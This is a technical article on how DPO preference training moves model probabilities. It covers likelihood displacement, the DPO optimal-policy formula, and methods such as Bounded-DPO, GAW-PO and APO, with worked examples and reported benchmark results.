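| Probability before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change from the pull alone | −0.0144 | +0.0018 | +0.0126 |
| Change from the push alone | +0.0264 | −0.0258 | −0.0006 |
| Change from both | +0.012 | −0.024 | +0.012 |

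Half of the probability that B loses goes to C, and the other half goes to A, which the labeller never saw. A gains because the rejected answer, B, was more likely than the chosen answer, C, so lowering B frees more probability than raising C uses up. If the labeller had preferred B to C, the signs would be reversed, with B gaining 0.024 and A and C losing 0.012 each.

The policy usually writes A, so whether the update improves the policy depends on how good A is. Suppose B scores 4 out of ten and C scores 6. If A scores 9, the update raises the average score of the policy's answers by 0.084. If A scores 1, the update lowers the average by 0.012, even though the label was correct and C, the better answer of the pair, became more likely.

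The general rule follows from the formulas above. If $q$ stands for an answer's quality and $\bar q$ for the average quality of what the policy writes, the average changes by

$$\Delta \bar q = h\,\big[\,p_w\,(q_w - \bar q) + p_l\,(\bar q - q_l)\,\big].$$

Raising the chosen answer's logit helps if that answer is better than the policy's average, and lowering the rejected answer's logit helps if that answer is worse than average. When A is a 9, the policy's average is 7.2. Raising C lowers the average by 0.012 because C is below it, while lowering B raises the average by 0.096. When A is a 1, the average is 2.4. Raising C now raises the average by 0.036, but lowering B reduces it by 0.048 because B is above it. The same correct comparison therefore helps the strong policy only by lowering B, and the weak policy only by raising C. This describes one step, and the policy that DPO finally converges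 to also depends on how often labellers prefer C.

### How the chosen answer can become less likely

In the three-answer model, an update on a single pair always makes the chosen answer more likely, because $1 - p_w + p_l$ can't be negative. In real DPO runs, the chosen and rejected answers often both become less likely, and the probability goes to other answers. The loss still falls because the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

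Training on other pairs can lower the chosen answer's probability, for instance if that answer is rejected in another pair. But Razin and colleagues also produced the drop with a single prompt and one-token answers. They took statements that a model can agree or disagree with, briefly trained three models by SFT to reply with the preferred token, and ran DPO on one statement at a time. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

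| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

Displacement from "Yes" to another spelling of "yes" is harmless. In the other three cases, the model moved towards the opposite of the answer it was supposed to prefer.

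A real network's logits cannot change independently of one another. The network condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and each token has its own list of the same length. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. An update on a pair moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, which changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

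Yes can gain probability from a comparison that prefers No to Never. Suppose the hidden representation and each token's list are reduced to one number measuring affirmation, with Yes at $+1$, No at $-1$ and Never at $-2$. No minus Never is $+1$, so the update moves the hidden representation towards affirmation. A step of 0.1 changes the logits of Yes, No and Never by $+0.1$, $-0.1$ and $-0.2$. If their probabilities were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, Yes gains about 0.019, No loses about 0.008 and Never loses about 0.011. No becomes more likely relative to Never, as intended, but only because Never's probability falls by a larger proportion. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which raises No directly, so displacement occurs only when the effect of the shared hidden representation is larger.

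Longer answers have a hidden representation at every token, and their similarity matters too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these representations over the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert H_w \rVert^2$ approximates how strongly the pull raises the chosen answer, and $\langle H_w, H_l \rangle$ approximates how much the push on the rejected answer also lowers the chosen one. The score is the second term minus the first. If $H_w$ is $(3,1)$, a rejected answer with $H_l = (4,1)$ scores $13 - 10 = 3$, and one with $H_l = (1,4)$ scores $7 - 10 = -3$. The exact expression has coefficients that depend on the token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients are positive in practice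 and set them all to one.

The score was tested on two public preference datasets by ranking the pairs by score and training models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the chosen answers' log-probabilities more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised them. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits that turn one answer into the other, did not predict how far the log-probabilities fell. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, because the representations of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product and a longer answer contributes more representations.

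One experiment used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Training on these pairs instead reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

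These models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the requests. Labeling such pairs is a waste if the aim is to measure the reward, but training on them with DPO did harm. When two answers are so alike that their probabilities move together, the chosen answer's lead grows slowly and the weight stays near one half, so the push continues at nearly full strength. Pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect when Razin and colleagues trained on them separately. When they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusals increased. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate by less.

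The experiment shows that a competent policy can lose a skill by training on comparisons of its own good answers, but not that this usually happens. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is mostly harmless. There are many good replies to a professor, for example, so probability that leaves one may well move to another. In mathematics, by contrast, DPO tends to weaken reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this to the small number of correct answers to a mathematical problem.

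### Why probability collects on the likeliest answer

When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute much of this gain to the push away from the rejected answer. The table for the three-answer policy illustrates their explanation. The push alone took 0.0258 from the rejected answer B and gave 0.0264 to A, with the extra 0.0006 coming from C. The push raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so the most likely one gains the most, and an unlikely one can lose probability even though its logit rises.

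The effect is stronger when the rejected answer was already unlikely. If we add a fourth answer D to the example, the probabilities might be 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.099 for C and 0.001 for D. Pushing D down with the same step size then lowers its probability by only 0.0001, but raises the probability of A, already the most likely answer, by 0.0085. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C.

The pull cancels this side effect exactly in the three-answer model, but only partly in real answers. The polite and blunt replies may share an opening, but once they differ, the pull changes the next-token distributions that follow the polite beginning, and the push changes those that follow the blunt one. From that point, the pull and push affect each other only through the shared parameters.

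Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs written in advance by other sources. During training they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, of paraphrases of both, and of unrelated text. DPO lowered all of them. To find where the probability went, they summed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen answers. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, while SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why some models start to repeat phrases.

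This account and the one by Razin and colleagues describe two parts of the same process. Representation similarity determines which logits rise, and the softmax then multiplies each change by the probability the answer already had. In both accounts, the answers a policy already tends to give therefore have an advantage whenever the update pushes towards them.

Ren and Sutherland's explanation implies an odd remedy, which is to train the model by SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely, so pushing them down should do less damage elsewhere. Before DPO, this model won 47 percent of comparisons against a model given ordinary SFT, with ChatGPT as judge. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 percent with Claude 3. After six passes, the figures were 67 and 54 percent. The result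 supports the explanation, but many of the rejected answers in these datasets were reasonable, so the extra SFT may also have taught the model something useful.

### Does DPO push harder than it pulls?

Several recent papers argue that DPO mainly teaches models to avoid bad answers because its loss is lopsided. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_l}\right| = \frac{p_l}{p_w}.$$

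Ma and colleagues call this gradient imbalance and consider it the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chosen answer with a probability of 0.10 and a rejected one with 0.02. Because the rejected answer is one fifth as likely, they conclude that the training signal on it is five times as strong.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't describe how far the probabilities move. Training changes probabilities only indirectly, by changing parameters and through them logits. In the model with free logits, one update raises the chosen answer's logit by $h$ and lowers the rejected answer's by $h$. The chosen answer's probability then rises by $0.092h$ and the rejected answer's falls by $0.022h$, so the chosen answer's probability moves about four times as far. The derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is large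 because the loss depends on the logarithm of that probability, and a small absolute change in a small probability is a large change in its logarithm. But because the probability is small, a change in the logit hardly moves it. In log-probabilities, the changes are $+0.92h$ and $-1.08h$, which is close to even. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and that the asymmetry appears only in probabilities. They also treat the asymmetry as a separate problem from likelihood displacement.

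DPO has more room to lower the rejected answer's log-probability than to raise the chosen one's, because a probability can't rise above one but its logarithm can fall without limit. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of one unit in implicit reward requires a change of 10 in the log-odds. Raising the chosen answer's probability to one would contribute only 0.92 to that change, so the rejected answer's probability would still have to fall to about 0.00001. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO can minimise its loss by sending the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. The upper limit matters less for long answers, whose log-probabilities may start at −130 and have plenty of room to rise.

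Cho and colleagues also observed the resulting behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it for 100 passes on 1 percent of a public dataset, which is far more repetition than developers normally use. Both the chosen and rejected answers lost probability, and the rejected ones lost it faster. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to a closely related gap in the DPO loss, which compares only the two answers in the pair and so does not account for the probability that goes to answers outside the data. This gap allows displacement to happen, but which pairs produce it depends on how similar the representations are.

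The gradient-imbalance argument is about derivatives with respect to probabilities, so a method that balances those derivatives makes DPO unbalanced in its log-probabilities. AdaDPO multiplies the pull towards the chosen answer by the ratio of the two answers' relative changes since the start of training, up to a factor of two. Chen and colleagues compared it with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trying 16 combinations of settings for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, AdaDPO's best length-corrected win rate was 48.3 percent, against 46.4 for DPO. On the harder requests of Arena-Hard, AdaDPO scored 41.5 against DPO's 42.9, within the margin of error, and the two methods tied on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval result suggests that this model would benefit from imitating these chosen answers somewhat more, but it isn't evidence that DPO pulls too weakly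 in general.

Balanced-DPO, Ma and colleagues' remedy, multiplies the pull and the push by two factors that add up to one, whereas DPO multiplies each by one. If the answers' log-probabilities are −130 and −150, the factors are 0.54 and 0.46, so the method shifts the balance only slightly but roughly halves $\beta$. On a safety dataset, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered its harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. These gains are harder to interpret because the smaller $\beta$ could account for part of them.

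### Limiting the push

The simplest protection against displacement is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Cho and colleagues point out that this changes the method considerably. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the pull towards the chosen answer by 0.05 at the start of training, and by less as the weight shrinks. An SFT term with a coefficient of one adds a pull twenty times as strong, which doesn't shrink in this way. The model then mostly imitates the chosen answers, so a policy that already writes better ones would get worse.

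Bounded-DPO, a method from Cho and colleagues, limits the push away from the rejected answer. It replaces the policy's probability of that answer in the loss with a mixture, usually half policy and half reference model. However unlikely the rejected answer becomes, the mixture stays above half the answer's original probability, so pushing the answer further down soon stops reducing the loss. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer then never falls below half its starting probability, as long as every step lowers the loss. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus SFT and 72.7 with plain DPO. They ran each configuration only once, so these differences could be partly chance.

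Dutulescu and colleagues address the spill-over directly. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain nine correct lines and one error, and DPO pushes down all ten. Their method, GAW-PO, compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the chosen answer and with the average gradient of all chosen answers. If the gradients point in similar directions, pushing the token down would also make the chosen answers less likely, so the method weakens the push. It keeps more of the ordinary penalty on tokens whose gradients conflict with those of the chosen answers.

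The researchers tested GAW-PO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after SFT, with about 209,000 preference pairs and three runs per method. Averaged over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, GAW-PO scored 42.0, DPO 41.0 and the SFT model without preference training 39.9. GAW-PO beat DPO by more than four points on one reasoning benchmark but scored more than three points lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Computing the token weights took about 63 hours of GPU time, compared with 40 for a training run, but the weights can be reused for any number of runs on the same data.

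The difference became much larger when Dutulescu and colleagues reduced $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. DPO did best at $\beta = 0.02$ and lost nearly all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and averaged 47.8 at 0.002, better than DPO at any value they tried. To test whether GAW-PO did better only because it pushes less, they also tried random and uniform token weights with the same average. Both did worse than the gradient-based weights, which suggests that much of the damage from strong DPO comes from pushing down tokens that good answers also need.

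## What policy does DPO converge to, and how much does the chosen answer's quality matter?

Developers train on many thousands of pairs, and the updates from different pairs partly cancel because the same answer can win one comparison and lose another. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the policy at which these updates balance. They also argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and sets a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. Their formula holds under its assumptions but does not imply a ceiling.

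### The policy at which pull and push balance

For a given prompt, $W(y)$ is the share of answer $y$ among the chosen answers, and $L(y)$ is its share among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues assume that each pair combines a random draw from $W$ with an independent draw from $L$. Pairs fit this assumption when an answer's source determines whether it is labelled chosen or rejected. In the pairs that Ettinger and colleagues built from a large and a small Qwen model, $W$ and $L$ were the two models' distributions.

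Minimising the DPO loss then amounts to solving a classification problem: given two answers $a$ and $b$, which of them came from the chosen pile? Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected occur with frequency $W(a)L(b)$, and the reverse with frequency $W(b)L(a)$. The share of these pairs in which $a$ is the chosen answer is therefore

$$\frac{W(a)L(b)}{W(a)L(b)+W(b)L(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{W(a)}{L(a)} - \log\frac{W(b)}{L(b)}\right).$$

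A logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share. DPO predicts $\sigma(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b))$, so at the optimum the implicit reward equals $\log (W/L)$ plus a constant. Writing out the implicit reward and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{W(y)}{L(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues stress that this result does not require labellers to follow the Bradley–Terry model. However, independence already gives the share above the Bradley–Terry form, with $\log(W/L)$ in place of the hidden reward. This log-ratio measures how much more common an answer is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, so it matches quality only to the extent that better answers have higher ratios.

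The same policy also minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, W) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, L) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which rewards the policy for being close to the chosen answers, far from the rejected ones and close to the reference model. The first two terms combine into $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log (W(y)/L(y))]$, so this is the RLHF objective with $\log(W/L)$ as the reward.

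### Imitation, avoidance and everything between

The formula is simplest at $\beta = 1$. If the rejected answers come from the reference model, $L$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the optimal policy is $W$, the same policy that perfect SFT on the chosen answers would give. If instead the chosen answers come from the reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^2/L$. The policy already writes answers like the chosen ones, so it learns only to avoid what is typical of the rejected ones.

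Most datasets lie between these cases. Suppose a prompt has one good, one middling and one bad answer.

| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chosen answers ($W$) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rejected answers ($L$) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ratio $W/L$ | 3.00 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Reference × ratio | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| DPO optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
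| SFT on the chosen answers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The chosen answers here are worse than the reference model's own, and in 16 percent of the pairs the chosen answer is worse than the rejected one. Imitating the chosen answers would cut the share of good answers from 60 to 30 percent, but DPO raises it to 80 percent because good answers are three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones.

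Developers usually set $\beta$ far below one. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range and used 0.1 in all their runs. At 0.1, the exponent is ten, so the ratios of 3, 1.33 and 0.5 become factors of about 59,000, 18 and 0.001, and the optimal policy writes the good answer more than 99.9 percent of the time.

At this setting, the optimal policy no longer simply imitates the chosen answers, even when the rejected answers are drawn from the reference model. The optimum becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(W/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{10}$, which greatly exaggerates the differences between $W$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the chosen answers are only slightly better than the reference model's, with probabilities of 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07, the optimal policy writes the good answer 94 percent of the time. A small $\beta$ amplifies mistakes in the same way. If noise in the data makes one answer's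 ratio 10 percent too high, its odds relative to every other answer become 2.6 times too high.

### When are the chosen answers a ceiling?

DPO's optimal policy can be much better than the chosen answers. In the table, 80 percent of the policy's answers are good, compared with 30 percent of the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues nevertheless infer from their formula that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits DPO, and they call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect a model to write much better answers than those. They point to the case in which $\beta$ is one and the rejected answers come from the reference model, where the optimal policy is exactly $W$, but this is a special case.

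Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, study the opposite case, in which the chosen answers come from the reference model. They ask which rejected answers would make DPO converge to a given target policy $\pi^*$, and find

$$L(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model is the one in the table, the chosen answers are 60 percent good, 30 percent middling and 10 percent bad, and the target policy's answers are 90, 9 and 1 percent. At $\beta = 1$, the rejected answers would have to be 17 percent good, 42 percent middling and 42 percent bad to reach that target. At $\beta = 0.1$, a mix of 55, 33 and 12 percent is enough, which is hardly worse than the chosen answers. In theory, then, chosen answers no better than the policy's own can lead to a much better policy.

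Won and colleagues tested this on artificial distributions over a fixed set of classes. They drew the chosen samples from the reference distribution and the rejected samples from the one the theory prescribes. DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses, which confirms the formula. But the classes were neither good nor bad, so the test doesn't show that a language model would improve. A developer also can't compute the ideal rejected answers without already knowing the target policy.

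A ceiling does appear if the rejected answers keep up with the policy. Pan and colleagues consider a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes each new rejected answer. They show that this is close to SFT on the chosen answers. The reason is that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

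As long as every pair has the same weight, the push away from the rejected answers cancels out on average, and only the pull towards the chosen ones remains. The weights stay nearly equal while the implicit rewards are small. Allowing for small changes in the weight, Pan and colleagues find that training approximately minimises

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim W}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

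The first term is the SFT loss, and the second is a mild penalty for leaving the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. The result relies on a straight-line approximation that becomes poor once the chosen answer leads by about two units of implicit reward, where it gives a weight of zero instead of the true 0.12.

The balance condition shows where this kind of training settles. Setting $L$ equal to the policy itself gives

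$$\pi \;\propto\; W^{1/(1+\beta)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

With the table's numbers and $\beta = 0.1$, the result is 0.326, 0.397 and 0.277, which is nearly $W$. The same chosen answers that raised the policy's share of good answers above 99.9 percent now lower it from 60 to 33 percent. Whenever the policy writes a better answer than the chosen one, the method marks the better answer as rejected.

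An earlier method, SPIN, has a similar limit. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), the chosen answers come from an SFT dataset, and the model from the previous round writes the rejected ones. If the policy can represent the distribution of the chosen answers, training comes to rest there. Each round follows the formula with the previous policy $\pi_t$ as both the reference model and the source of rejected answers:

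$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{W}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. Measured in log-probabilities, one perfectly optimised round multiplies the policy's deviation from $W$ by $1 - 1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy arrives in one round. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is $-9$, so the policy would overshoot and land nine times as far away on the other side. The SPIN paper accordingly recommends a larger $\lambda$ as the policy approaches the chosen answers.

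### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent, that the data cover every possible answer, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The chosen and rejected answers are not independent when a judge picks between two answers, because the choice depends on both. Suppose a policy writes a polite and a blunt reply equally often, and the polite one's reward is two units higher. Labellers prefer the polite reply in 88 percent of mixed pairs, and DPO's true optimum reproduces the two-unit gap. But half of all pairs contain two polite or two blunt replies, so polite replies make up only 69 percent of the chosen answers and 31 percent of the rejected ones. With these shares, the $W/L$ formula gives a gap of 1.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula therefore understates the final odds of the polite reply by a factor of about 50.

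Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, give a version that doesn't need independence:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This version uses the odds that $a$ beats $b$ when the two are compared, not how often each appears among the chosen answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, if one source writes both answers and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO therefore has the same optimum for every source that writes each possible answer at least occasionally. Under these conditions, replacing a weak writer with a strong one would improve the chosen answers without changing the final policy.

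If the labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the source of the answers matters even with unlimited data. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with 60 percent probability. No set of rewards fits all three preferences, because the first two imply 69 percent for A over C. If the source almost never writes B, most comparisons are between A and C, and the learned reward gap between them approaches 0.41. If the source almost always writes B, most comparisons involve B, and the gap between A and C approaches 0.81. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of A over C by about 58 with the first source and about 3,300 with the second.

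Coverage is a harder condition to meet. Pan and colleagues present a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. But their proof updates each answer's log-probability separately, without requiring the probabilities to add up to one. In the earlier three-answer example, A gained probability although it was not in the pair. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes the weaker and more accurate claim that DPO provides little direct signal for raising good answers if the chosen ones are rarely good. The paper also finds that better-written prompts improve both the best and the worst answers a model samples, so the quality of the chosen answers depends partly on the prompts.

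In a real dataset, most long answers occur only once, so the measured ratio $W/L$ is either infinite or zero. Many different policies then fit a pair perfectly because, as Cho and colleagues pointed out, giving the rejected answer zero probability is enough to minimise the loss. The formula can describe real training only to the extent that the network generalises between similar answers.

Training also stops short of the loss's minimum. Kim and colleagues attribute this to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation, and their experiments support this view. They constructed a family of losses with the same optimal policy as DPO, so the choice of loss would not matter if optimisation were complete. In practice, several of these losses gave both higher win rates and more varied answers than DPO did.

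### Varying the chosen and rejected answers

Pan and colleagues tested how much answer quality matters using Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the model with DPO on answer pairs with different combinations of ranks. The table shows the average reward-model scores of the training answers and the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The win rate before DPO was 12.7 percent.

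| Chosen / rejected | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

Replacing low-ranked chosen answers with the best ones raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Replacing high-ranked rejected answers with the worst ones raised it by 2.9 points, although this changed the reward-model score by more. Per unit of change in score, improving the chosen answers raised the win rate about five times as much as worsening the rejected ones. When the best answers were paired with low-ranked ones, using on-policy answers in a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent.

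Better chosen answers also widen the quality gap if the rejected answers stay the same, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen and rejected answers together, with the gap held nearly constant, added 8.7 points when the gap was about 3.5 units and 7.1 when it was about 1.4. With identical chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 units added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

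The $W/L$ formula doesn't predict this asymmetry, because $W$ and $L$ have exponents of the same size. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen answers are rare. This is true as long as the answers on which they differ are much more common among the rejected answers than among the chosen ones. If 1 percent of the chosen answers are bad, it hardly matters whether 10 or 50 percent of the rejected ones are, since $W/L$ is small either way. But if only half a percent of the rejected answers are bad, $W/L$ is 2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO multiplies the weight of the bad answers by 1,024.

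The starting model's weakness is a more likely explanation. Its win rate was 12.7 percent, so it probably had much to gain from imitation. SFT on the best answers alone raised its win rate to 35.8 percent, almost as high as the rate it reached through DPO with the best and worst answers. A more capable model would have less to gain from the same chosen answers, but Pan and colleagues did not vary the starting model.

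The experiments also don't establish that the chosen answers limit how good the trained model's answers can get. Showing that would require scoring the trained model's answers with the same reward model and finding that they never surpass the chosen ones, but Pan and colleagues compared the trained models on benchmarks instead. Low-ranked chosen answers doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but without such scores it is unclear whether those answers were better or worse than what the model already wrote. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, DPO with low-ranked chosen answers lowered the model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5, while DPO with the best ones lowered it only to 72.3.

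Online DPO with fixed chosen answers performed similarly to SFT, as predicted. On UltraFeedback, online DPO had a win rate of 37.6 percent, against 35.8 percent for SFT on the same chosen answers, and the two differed by less than a point on the other four benchmarks. Ordinary DPO with the worst answers as the rejected ones did better than SFT on all four of those benchmarks, although the two methods used different learning rates.

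| Trained on the best UltraFeedback answers | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO, current policy's answers rejected | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst answers rejected | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

All three methods used the same chosen answers, so ordinary DPO's advantage probably comes from the contrast with the worst answers. SFT never uses this contrast, and in online DPO it largely averages out.

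## Can a strong model learn from two answers worse than its own?

Suppose a policy's answers usually deserve nine out of ten, and a developer trains it on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves eight and the rejected one six. Every label is correct, but the policy would get worse by copying the chosen answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* to argue that preference training can harm a good model. The situation is common. They wanted to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but about 80 percent of the chosen answers they took from UltraFeedback came from models that rank below it on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes.

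In the simplified model with free logits, one DPO step on such a pair changes the policy's average quality in proportion to

$$p_w\,(8-9) + p_l\,(9-6) = 3p_l - p_w.$$

If the policy averages nine, making the eight more likely hurts it and making the six less likely helps it. The step therefore helps overall as long as the policy is less than three times as likely to write the eight as the six. A policy that averages nine probably writes eights far more often than sixes, so the worry is reasonable if the pairs are on-policy. If other models wrote the answers, both may be about equally unlikely under the policy, and then the step helps. In a real network, though, much of the effect comes from changes to similar answers, which this formula leaves out.

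### Deciding whether the chosen answer should rise or fall

DPO only requires the chosen answer to gain on the rejected one. Anchored preference optimization (APO), the method of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, also specifies which way the chosen answer's probability should move. It comes in two main versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l),$$

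where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. APO-zero raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one, which suits a policy that writes worse answers than the chosen ones. APO-down is meant for a policy that already writes better ones. It lowers both answers, but the rejected one more.

In APO-down, the two terms of the loss push the chosen answer in opposite directions, each in proportion to the slope of $\sigma(z)$, which is 0.25 at $z=0$ and shrinks as $z$ moves away from zero. At the start of training both slopes are 0.25, so the pushes cancel and the first update only lowers the rejected answer. Once the rejected answer has lost one unit of implicit reward, the upward push on the chosen answer has dropped to 0.20 while the downward push is still 0.25, so the chosen answer starts to fall as well.

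D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and four kinds of pairs. One set used the dataset's existing answers, and another used two of the model's own answers, judged by GPT-4-turbo. In the other two sets, the rejected answer was always the model's own. The chosen answer was a new one from GPT-4-turbo in one set and GPT-4-turbo's light revision of the model's answer in the other. In one example of a revision, the prompt lists five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The model at one point counts only two in Paris, and the revision corrects the number to three while keeping the answer's outline.

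The table shows the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 passes through the data. The model scored 41.45 percent before training.

| Chosen and rejected answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing answers, mostly from weaker models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
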